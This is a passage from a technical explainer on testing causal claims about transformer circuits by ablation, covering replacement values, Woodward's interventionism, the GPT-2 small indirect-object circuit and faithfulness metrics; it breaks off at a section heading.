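# Testing Causal Claims About Neural Network Circuits by Ablation: Stability, Proportionality and Invariance

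## What ablation is, and what it means for a component to be a cause

Ablation is an experimental method for finding out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher replaces the output of one part of a trained network with an uninformative value, runs the network again on the same inputs, and compares the new output with the old. If a language model can no longer complete a certain kind of sentence after the replacement, the researcher infers that the part helped to produce the right completion. The method is used mainly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to a programmer trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

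Inferring a cause from an ablation result can go wrong in several ways. The replacement value may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Other parts may compensate for the loss, so an important part appears to do nothing. The effect may also occur with one set of sentences but not another. The philosopher of science James Woodward explains causation in terms of experimental manipulation. His account provides a way to specify which tests an ablation result must pass before it supports a causal claim.

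### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

At each token position the network holds a vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer then adds two terms to it. With r for the stream, a for the output of the layer's attention heads and m for the output of its MLP block, layer i computes

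r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through it.

The term a(i) is a sum over several attention heads, which run independently and in parallel. A head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and it "attends" to the positions with large weights. It reads from the stream at those positions and writes the result to the stream at the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block contains a layer of neurons and transforms the information at each position separately, without moving it between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads.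 The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

Because these outputs are added together, a researcher can replace one term and leave the other terms from that layer unchanged. Every later layer then receives the altered stream. The replacement can therefore change the logits directly, and also indirectly by changing the outputs of later heads and MLP blocks.

### Circuits and replacement values

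A component is any part of the network that a researcher can ablate, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or a learned feature (a direction in activation space that a separate method has identified as meaningful). A circuit is a subset of components and connections claimed to produce a given behaviour, and its complement is the rest of the network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) tests what a circuit does by itself by ablating the complement and letting the circuit run.

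Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, and the choice of value matters a good deal. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. Zero may also be off-distribution, meaning that the network does not produce it on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation, which uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the reference set and removes whatever varies. For example, if a head always outputs a name, but the name depends on the sentence, its mean activation still indicates that there is a name but not which one.

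### Causes as things one could manipulate

Woodward's basic idea is that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Woodward gives precise conditions, but roughly, an intervention on X is a change to X that affects Y only through X and is independent of Y's other causes. The standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both the fall and the storm. Moving the needle by hand at random times would not affect storms, so the needle's position does not cause them.

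Some components of a neural network correlate with an output without causing it, just as a barometer reading correlates with a storm. For example, a head may encode the name "Mary" whenever the model is about to predict "Mary", even though nothing downstream uses the head's output. Ablation can distinguish such a head from one that causes the prediction, provided the ablation amounts to an intervention, but observation alone cannot.

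How large the effect is depends on what the researcher compares with what. The encyclopedia entry defines the causal effect of a change in X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, as

Y(set X = x, in B) − Y(set X = x′, in B)

For an ablation, x is the activation the component would normally have, x′ is the replacement value, and B covers the prompt and the state of the rest of the network. A statement that head 9.9 contributes a certain amount to a behaviour is incomplete without x′ and B, because the amount depends on both.

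The minimal condition is also easy to meet. In a network where every component adds its output to one stream, a large enough change to almost any head will shift the logits a little, so by this condition almost any head is a cause of almost any output. Researchers want to know whether a causal relation is a good one to rely on, and philosophers have proposed ways to distinguish causal relations by degree.

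### Three tests and a mismatch of words

The first test, stability across ablation methods, checks whether the causal result stays the same when the replacement value or the ablation procedure changes. Suppose a tenant thinks the refrigerator is causing a hum in the kitchen. Unplugging the refrigerator and cutting the power to the whole kitchen should each stop the hum. If only cutting the power stops it, the hum is probably coming from something else on the same line.

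A description of a cause is proportional if it includes the detail that makes a difference to the effect, and no more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. Any single carcinogen in the smoke accounts for only a narrow subset of cases, whereas smoking makes a difference to most of them. Causes in a network can be described at the level of a neuron, a feature, a head, a subspace or a step in an algorithm, and philosophers disagree about how much low-level detail a good explanation should have.

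Invariance across contexts means that the causal relation persists when prompts, tasks, training runs or models change. In *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, on The Brains Blog, Woodward borrows the philosopher David Lewis's example of a shot through the heart at close range, which would have killed the victim in almost any weather and at any income. By contrast, a sheet of paper dropped from a tall building lands where it does only because of the particular wind and traffic at the time.

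These labels differ from Woodward's. In Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, a generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold under some interventions on the variables that figure in it. Continuing to hold while unrelated things change is not enough. A relation may hold over only a certain range of values of the cause. For example, a spring's restoring force is proportional to its extension until someone stretches the spring too far. "Stability" concerns background conditions, as when smoking causes cancer in people with quite different diets. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, point out that Woodward does not use the terms consistently. In some places he uses "invariance" for the background kind too, and in the blog post it is an umbrella term for both.

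Interpretability researchers have added a further requirement, that different ablation methods agree. Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, part of an online guide to testing claims about circuits, measures how much a component's rank varies between zero, mean, resampling and noise ablation. The guide treats high disagreement as a violation of Woodward's invariance "at the meta-level", which overstates the connection. Different methods set the component to different values, so their agreement is some evidence about invariance over values of the cause. But on Woodward's account, a single genuine intervention that changes the outcome is enough for causation, and two replacement values may have different effects, just as a spring pulls harder when stretched ten centimetres than when stretched one. Disagreement between methods therefore doesn't refute a causal claim by itself,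 but it is a reason to ask which method was a proper intervention and which contrast the claim was about.

| Term | What changes | Nearest term in Woodward |
|---|---|---|
| Stability across ablation methods | Replacement value or ablation procedure | None; partly overlaps with invariance over values of the cause |
| Proportionality | Level of description | Proportionality |
| Invariance across contexts | Prompts, tasks, training runs, models | Stability (sometimes "invariance") |

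The tests also interact, because a causal claim that looks unstable across contexts may only need a better description of the cause. For example, Blanchard and colleagues compare "high cholesterol causes heart disease" with the same claim about low-density cholesterol. The second claim holds in more contexts because it excludes high-density cholesterol, which is harmless.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

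The best-known circuit in a language model is the one for indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley described in 2022. In a typical prompt, the first clause has Mary and John going to a store, and the second breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject, whose name has already occurred twice. The team generated such sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 names.

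Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. In a sentence with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 is about 35. The indirect object had a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on IOI, presumably because it scores the answer against all other tokens and not just the other name.

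According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attribute this algorithm to 26 attention heads.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject to the token after its first mention |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and where |
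| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over copying when the name movers are ablated |

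The team found these heads by working backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced only the signal that runs directly to the output with the corresponding signal from a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference. The difference dropped sharply when they did this to 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, and rose for 10.7 or 11.10. They then looked for earlier heads that influence the name movers, and continued back through the network in the same way.

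The evidence for the roles is uneven. It is strong for the name movers. In a separate test on name tokens, all three had the input name among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads also passed a demanding test. When the researchers gave these heads activations that carried the wrong position for "John" but left the name unchanged, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. For the duplicate token and induction heads, Wang and colleagues list checks they had no time to make.

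Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, changed their contribution. The researchers had not expected this effect, which is known as compensation or self-repair. They kept the eight backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, so the total of 26 heads partly depends on that choice.

The circuit has since become well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may therefore just be recalling it from its training data.

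### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is how much of the full model's performance the circuit keeps when its complement is ablated. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the mean logit difference when only C runs normally. Wang and colleagues measure the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

and find it to be 0.46. The circuit alone therefore reaches 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87, the figure of 87% that later papers quote. The appendix on minimality, however, starts from a logit difference of 2.62 for the circuit with no head removed. That would make the share 74%, and Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

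The 87% also depends on how they ran the test. They used mean ablation, with averages taken from sentences containing three different names. Averages from the IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because every IOI sentence repeats a name. They also ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running. Ablating all MLP blocks after the first drops the full model's logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task without them. Mechanistic Validity cites 2024 work by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders in which the same circuit's faithfulness falls below 50% under other ablation methods.

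A circuit can have high faithfulness and still omit part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads and with fewer of the others. Its gap was only 0.1, which corresponds to 97%, better than the full circuit. They explain the problem with a toy case in which a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which suffices for the behaviour. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half the mechanism.

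Completeness is meant to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit, the score

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where C ∖ K is the circuit without K and M ∖ K is the full model without K. In the toy case, let K be the one sub-circuit the researcher found. The circuit now has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other copy, and the score is large. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A greedy search, which adds heads to K one at a time, found subsets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (That this is also the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) By the paper's own strictest test, the IOI circuit is incomplete.

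Minimality asks whether the circuit contains passengers. For each head v there should be some subset K of the other heads for which

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

is large, meaning that removing v makes a difference once K is already gone. Take S-inhibition head 7.9. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scores 0.92, and with 7.9 removed as well it scores 0.24. The difference of 0.68 is 19% of 3.56. At the other end, backup head 9.0 manages 0.04, or about 1%. Wang and colleagues set no pass mark, a threshold that a measure must reach for the criterion to count as met, and they accept 1% as nontrivial. The absolute value hides something too. Head 9.6, a name mover, qualifies with a difference of 0.20, but there the logit difference went up when they removed it, from 1.91 to 2.11.

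Current papers often use normalised versions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a far larger model than GPT-2 small. With m for the performance measure, averaged over the test inputs, and ∅ for the network with every node ablated, they define

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

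completeness = [m(complement of C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The 87% for IOI does not subtract this baseline, which is equivalent to assuming that m(∅) is zero. If ablating everything had left a hypothetical logit difference of 0.5, the normalised figure would be 2.60 / 3.06, or 85%.

"Completeness" means different things in the two papers. Arora and colleagues use it to measure how much of the behaviour remains when the researcher ablates the circuit itself. Necessity is how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit, so low completeness indicates high necessity. Faithfulness measures sufficiency, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Neither metric tests specificity, which requires measuring whether the same ablation damages other behaviours just as badly.

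## Choosing a replacement value that makes the ablation a proper intervention

Measuring faithfulness, completeness and minimality requires running the model with some components set to a replacement value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that researchers often leave the choice of this value implicit, along with the metric and the reference inputs. The replacement value determines which contrast the ablation measures and affects whether the ablation is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

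### What each method removes

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x, ã the value that replaces it, and D a set of reference inputs.

| Method | Replacement value | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ã = 0 | The component's average output and all variation around it | Nothing |
| Mean | ã = E[a(x′)], with x′ from D | The variation around the average | The average over D |
| Resample | ã = a(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | The link between the activation and the current input | The component's usual range of activations |
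| Added Gaussian noise | ã = a(x) + ε, with ε from N(0, σ²) | A share of the signal that grows with σ | The rest of the signal |
| Matched Gaussian noise | ã drawn from N(μ, s²), with μ and s² estimated on D | The link to the current input, and correlations between dimensions | The mean and spread of each dimension |
| Optimal | ã = the constant c that minimises the ablated model's expected loss on D | All information about the current input | A constant fitted to the task |

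Zero and mean ablation remove different parts of a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average over D and δ(x) is the deviation on this input. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when a model learns to reason, uses zero ablation to test what happens when a head is removed entirely. It treats a large drop in performance as evidence of necessity under complete removal, not as an estimate of what the head's information normally contributes.

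Like mean ablation, resampling removes what varies across D and keeps what is constant, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders. But mean ablation gives later layers one averaged activation, while resampling gives them a real activation from a different input. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), mean ablation averages the activations, whereas resampling averages the effects. A single random draw therefore gives little information, and the researcher has to average the result over many draws.

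Researchers can add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings or to the activation itself, or they can replace the activation with noise. Causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, adds noise to the embeddings and takes the component's activation from that corrupted run, so ã = a(x + ε). Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) warns that noise added to an activation may have no effect if the activation is much larger than the noise. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 barely changes an activation of 50. Matched noise avoids this problem because it replaces the activation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses matched noise with a separate mean and standard deviation for each dimension.

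*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes a less widely used replacement value, the neuron's most common activation, which the researcher finds by sorting the neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the fullest one. If a neuron outputs 1 on 90% of inputs and 5 on the rest, its most common activation is 1, while its mean is 1.4, which it never produces.

Counterfactual ablation pairs each input x with a partner π(x) and sets ã = a(π(x)). For indirect object identification, the partner might be the same sentence with different names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls this method resample ablation, but other papers use that term only for a random draw that ignores x, so readers have to check which procedure a paper uses.

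### Naming the reference inputs

A mean or a resample is undefined until the researcher specifies which inputs it comes from. Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name sentences, so their mean keeps the grammar and the template. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) average over the whole pretraining distribution, which is Python code, so their ablation also removes most of what the test prompts have in common. If a head only signals that the next word should be a name, it could look unimportant with the narrow reference set and important with the broad one, and both results would be correct.

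The replacement value can also depend on token position. Li and Janson, in the appendix to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), compute a separate mean for each position over 20,000 samples. They note that if one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own activation, so the replacement retains the information it should remove. Averaging over all positions avoids this problem, but it mixes positions where the component may do different things.

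*Conditional Co-Ablation* is a good example of how to report these choices. Its means are pooled over all token positions in 96 named IOI prompts, and each resample is one activation drawn uniformly from the same prompt-position pairs. For random replacements, it draws one value per head and uses that value in both conditions being compared, because otherwise a difference between them could just reflect a different draw.

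Taking replacement activations from a paired prompt can hide part of a circuit. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model must predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable, depending on whether earlier code initialised the variable as a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping in an activation from the other prompt leaves the name intact, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, the team got good scores much more easily this way, but found the circuits unsatisfying on inspection. Replacing the activation with its mean over the pretraining data removes the name as well.

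### A worked example

Suppose a component's output a is 1 on half of the reference inputs and 5 on the other half, and the next layer computes ReLU(a − 2), which is a − 2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The next layer's normal output is then 0 when a = 1 and 3 when a = 5. The effect of an ablation is this normal output minus the ablated one.

| Replacement | Ablated output | Effect when a = 5 | Effect when a = 1 |
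|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean: 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Resample: 1 or 5 | 0 or 3, average 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

On an input where a = 5, the component therefore contributes 3, 2 or 1.5 to the output, depending on the method. All three numbers are correct because each method compares 5 with something different. Zero ablation compares it with 0, and mean ablation compares it with 3. Resampling compares it with either 1 or 5, each equally likely, so half of the draws have an effect of 3 and the other half have no effect, which averages to 1.5.

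The average effect of resampling over both kinds of input is exactly 0, because resampling only shuffles the outputs among the inputs. An average of 0 doesn't mean that the component has no effect. The researcher should compare each ablated output with the correct or original output for that input. The mean squared difference from the original output is 4.5 for zero ablation, 2.5 for mean ablation and 4.5 for resampling.

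Neither 0 nor the mean, 3, is a natural activation here. Zero still does no special harm, because the ReLU gives the same output for 0 as for the natural value 1. The mean makes the next layer output 1, which it never does normally. An activation can therefore be off-distribution at the component but have an ordinary effect one step later, so researchers cannot assume that the mean is always less disruptive than zero.

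### Woodward's conditions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward describes interventions by means of an intervention variable I, which changes the candidate cause X in order to test its influence on Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions:

1. I alone determines the value of X and cuts X off from its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. I does not itself depend on anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
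4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for those on the path from I through X to Y.

In an ablation, I is the code that overwrites the activation X, and Y is the logit difference or another output measure.

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all fix the value of X, and so does matched noise. Added noise does not, because a(x) + ε still depends on what earlier layers computed. Geiger (2025) extends causal abstraction, a theory that relates neural networks to simpler causal models, to manipulations that transform a mechanism without replacing it. Researchers can therefore analyse added noise formally, but its effect is not the effect of removing the component.

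The encyclopedia illustrates the bypass condition with the placebo effect. Patients who take a drug may recover because they expect to, even if the drug does nothing. The equivalent mistake in ablation is altering something besides the component, for example with a wrongly placed hook. Unlike most laboratory experiments, ablation can be guaranteed to avoid this problem. If the code overwrites only the right activation, every effect on the output has to pass through that activation, because the later layers receive no other trace of the ablation.

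Mechanistic Validity nevertheless suggests that zero ablation might fail this condition because of nonlinear steps downstream, such as LayerNorm and softmax. Before each block reads the residual stream, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If zeroing one large head output lowers the standard deviation from 10 to 8, the contributions of all the other components reach the next block 25% larger. Softmax has a similar side effect because it turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1, so if one position loses weight, others gain it.

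These effects are real, but they run from the activation X through the normalisation to the output, so they are part of what X causes and do not bypass it. The objection works only if the researcher defines the cause more narrowly, as the information in the activation. Zeroing changes both the information and the size of the vector, and size has its own influence on the output. Philosophers call such a manipulation fat-handed. Resampling is less exposed to this problem because it keeps vectors at their usual size, although the new vector may still add up differently with the rest of the stream.

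Counterfactual ablation has trouble meeting the requirement that an intervention be independent of the outcome's other causes. In the encyclopedia's variant of the barometer example, the experimenter looks at the atmospheric pressure before setting the needle, so the needle still predicts storms. Likewise, a counterfactual replacement a(π(x)) depends on the prompt x, which also affects the output through every other component. Li and Janson call a method a total ablation if the replacement value ã is statistically independent of x, and a partial ablation if it may depend on x. Partial ablation can leave useful information about the prompt in place.

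This dependence doesn't matter for a single prompt, because the researcher can report the contrast between a(x) and a(π(x)). It matters for an average over many prompts, where the contrast changes along with the other causes of the output. The dependence also has an advantage, since a replacement from a similar prompt fits better with the activations around it.

The last condition is easy to meet. Earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer keep their normal values. Later components do change, and some may compensate for the loss, but they lie on the path from X to Y.

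### Whether unnatural values matter

All the total ablations, including zero ablation, therefore count as interventions on an activation. The dispute about unnatural values is over what a researcher may conclude from ablations that use them.

Redwood Research argues for resampling because it tests exactly what people usually mean when they say that a component doesn't matter. They mean that the behaviour may rely on the component producing its usual kind of output, but not on the information in that output about the particular input. The stronger claim that nothing uses the component's activations could be tested by inserting enormous numbers, but this would wreck the model in almost every case. *The Hydra Effect* also calls resampling probably the most principled method, because every replacement is a set of activations that occurred naturally, including any outlying dimensions with unusually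 large values.

Zero ablation can also make irrelevant components look relevant. Because components share the residual stream, zeroing an unimportant one may give important later components off-distribution inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation, and explains the result this way.

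Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a tiny network in which an unnatural activation gives a misleading answer. It takes a vector h with four entries and computes

u1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

A positive sum u1 + u2 + u3 means class A. The natural vectors for class A are [1, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0], which score 0.25 and 0.5. Those for class B are [0, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 1], which both score 0. Now take the difference between the two class averages, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5], and add it to the first B vector. The score rises to 0.5, and it looks as though the researcher has found how the network represents class A. But the whole score comes from u3, which is 0 on all four natural vectors. The intervention has switched on a pathway that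 the network does not otherwise use. (With the second B vector, the same addition works through u1, which a natural A vector also activates.)

The example shifts an activation rather than ablating it, but the same numbers are a problem for mean ablation. Both inputs belong to class A, but the mean of their vectors, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], has a score of 0, so it does not preserve class membership. Mean ablation reliably keeps only the part of the vector that is constant across inputs, and a later nonlinear step may not respond to the mean vector as if it had the property that all the inputs share.

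Resampling can also produce unnatural activations, because Grant and colleagues show that values that are natural separately may not be natural together. Suppose the natural activations in two dimensions fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that patching single coordinates exhaustively enough leaves the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured the activations produced by three common intervention methods, and all three diverged from the natural distribution by more than the natural baseline. In their view, this does not show that the methods are invalid.

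The opposing argument is that an intervention need not be natural, or even physically possible. The encyclopedia's example is the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Any real process that moved the moon, such as another massive body approaching, might disturb the tides directly and so fail the bypass condition. Woodward accepts the causal claim anyway, because Newtonian theory shows what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. The case is simpler for a neural network, since researchers can set the activation and run the calculation.

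Unnatural values can even be useful. If W is the weight matrix applied to an activation h, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result, however unusual h + v is. Grant and colleagues note that a researcher may want to add v to check that a direction is inert.

This reply supports the claim that the activation is a cause, but it doesn't show that the effect reveals how the network works on ordinary inputs. The encyclopedia ties statements about interventions to the background circumstances in which the causal model is supposed to hold, and an ablation that activates a normally silent pathway may fall outside those circumstances. Zero ablation is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can do without a head's output altogether. To test whether the name in that output drives the answer, it is better to replace the output with its mean over sentences in which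 the name varies, or with a value resampled from those sentences.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the intervention moves activations from their natural distribution, and testing it in several contexts because the damage may not show at first. One practical check is whether any ReLU unit that is inactive on natural inputs becomes active after the intervention. In an extended version of their network, with a third class and an added context value, the network classifies the shifted B vector as A when the context value is below 0.75 and as C when it is above, although context values below 1 never produce C on natural inputs.

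### Causal scrubbing and the case for the mean

Causal scrubbing generalizes resampling into a method for testing hypotheses about a network. The researcher states which activations represent which quantities, then replaces each activation with its value on another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

In Redwood Research's example, a network checks whether either of the first two numbers in its input exceeds 3, and the hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first one does. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's value on one input should be able to replace its value on the other. An activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can be replaced with its value on any input. Redwood's algorithm works backwards from the output, making these replacements throughout the network. Where several irrelevant activations feed the same node,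 it takes them all from one random input so that they stay consistent with each other. If the hypothesis is right, average performance should hardly change.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that their work falls short of this standard. They train small transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections, and then search for the smallest set of nodes that can perform a task with every other node fixed at its mean. Swapping activations that supposedly mean the same thing works for some of their tasks but not for others. In early experiments, the circuits also held up much less well when the irrelevant nodes were given random values from the pretraining data than when they were fixed at their means.

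They argue that the loss from using means is tolerable, and answer three objections from Redwood Research:

- Mean ablation takes the model off-distribution. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes that it supposedly does not need, and that in such cases it should hurt performance much more often than help.
- It has unpredictable effects on performance. They accept that it may add variance and make circuits look larger on average, but think it unlikely to make them look better than they are.
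- It removes variation that the model may need. To reduce this risk, they also ablate the circuit itself and confirm that performance collapses.

The defence is stronger for sufficiency than for necessity. A sufficiency test succeeds when performance survives ablation of the complement, so any extra damage from unnatural values makes the test harder to pass. The same damage makes a necessity test easier to pass, because that test succeeds when performance collapses. The check that Gao and colleagues offer against the third objection is a necessity test, so their first reply doesn't protect it. Searching for circuits under mean ablation is also risky, because an algorithm that selects the best-performing nodes may pick out the uncommon cases in which an unnatural value helps.

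### Optimal ablation

In 2024 Li and Janson proposed choosing the replacement by its consequences. They ask how well the model could have performed on the task without the component, and answer with the best constant:

c* = the value of c that minimises E[L(M(x; a = c), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x; a = c) is its prediction with the component held at c, and L is the loss between them. The value c* is found by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

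They reason that a replacement can do damage by deletion, which removes information the model needed, or by spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the other activations and produce a state that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance, so a good method should minimize spoofing.

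No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than optimal ablation. If g(c) is the expected loss when the component is held at c, then a random replacement that is independent of the input has an expected loss equal to an average of g over the possible replacements, which cannot be lower than the minimum of g. In the worked example, with squared difference as the loss, the best constant is 3.5, which gives an output of 1.5 on every input. Its loss is 2.25, compared with 2.5 for mean ablation and 4.5 for resampling.

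On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Since the optimal constant reveals no more about the input than the other methods do, Li and Janson attribute their extra loss to spoofing. On this account, about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation is an artefact for a typical component. Optimal ablation's ranking of components also agreed best with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907, against 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This agreement supports optimal ablation only to the extent that counterfactual ablation is a good benchmark, and Li and Janson argue that it is one among earlier methods.

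A low optimal loss shows that some constant could replace the component's output, not that the model could do without any output there. For example, if a head produced the same vector on every input in D and the model needed that vector, the optimal loss would be zero, but zero ablation might destroy the behaviour. The best constant may also be a value the component never outputs, such as 3.5 in the worked example. Because the constant is fitted to the task, a researcher should evaluate it on prompts that were not used to fit it.

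The computation required also limits the use of optimal ablation. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so each candidate circuit needs its own optimisation. Li and Janson found this intractable for ACDC, a search algorithm that tests a network's connections one at a time, and used gradient-based search methods instead.

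## Running a single ablation test with a sound metric and controls

Once a researcher has chosen a replacement value, the simplest test is to ablate one head at a time and record how much worse the model performs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran this test on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with zero ablation and examined which of its steps can go wrong.

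The target task is copying. The model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again (for example, "river table green moon. river table green"), and should continue with "moon". The comparison task is adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang generated 200 examples of each.

### Placing the intervention

At each token position, every head in GPT-2 small produces a vector of 64 numbers. The attention block joins the 12 vectors into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. With z₀ to z₁₁ for the heads' vectors, and W₀ to W₁₁ for the parts of the matrix that act on them, the block adds this to the residual stream:

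W₀z₀ + W₁z₁ + … + W₁₁z₁₁

The projection's input and output both have 768 entries, so they are easy to confuse. The first 64 entries of the input belong to head 0 alone, while each entry of the output is a sum over all 12 heads.

Suppose there are only two heads, each producing one number, with z₀ = 2 and z₁ = 3, and the projection computes their sum and their difference. The output is (5, −1). Ablating head 0 means setting z₀ to 0, which gives (3, −3). Setting the first entry of the output to 0 gives (0, −1). This removes both heads' contributions to the sum and leaves head 0's contribution to the difference in place, so it isn't an intervention on head 0 in Woodward's sense.

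Researchers usually ablate with a hook, a function that overwrites a module's input or output while the model runs. The correct hook for ablating an attention head acts on the input of the output projection, but Huang found a piece of existing code that hooked the output of the whole attention block instead. The two hooks gave almost unrelated effects for the 144 heads (r = 0.057, rank correlation 0.110), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap.

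A short test can catch this error. Huang's code checks that the hook zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input, leaves all other entries alone, and has no effect once removed. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) computes the slice from the actual width of that input, so its code also works for models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values. It also checks that removing all the heads gives the same result in any order. That check wouldn't reveal the misplaced hook, because zeroing every slice of the block's output removes all the heads too.

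### Choosing an output metric

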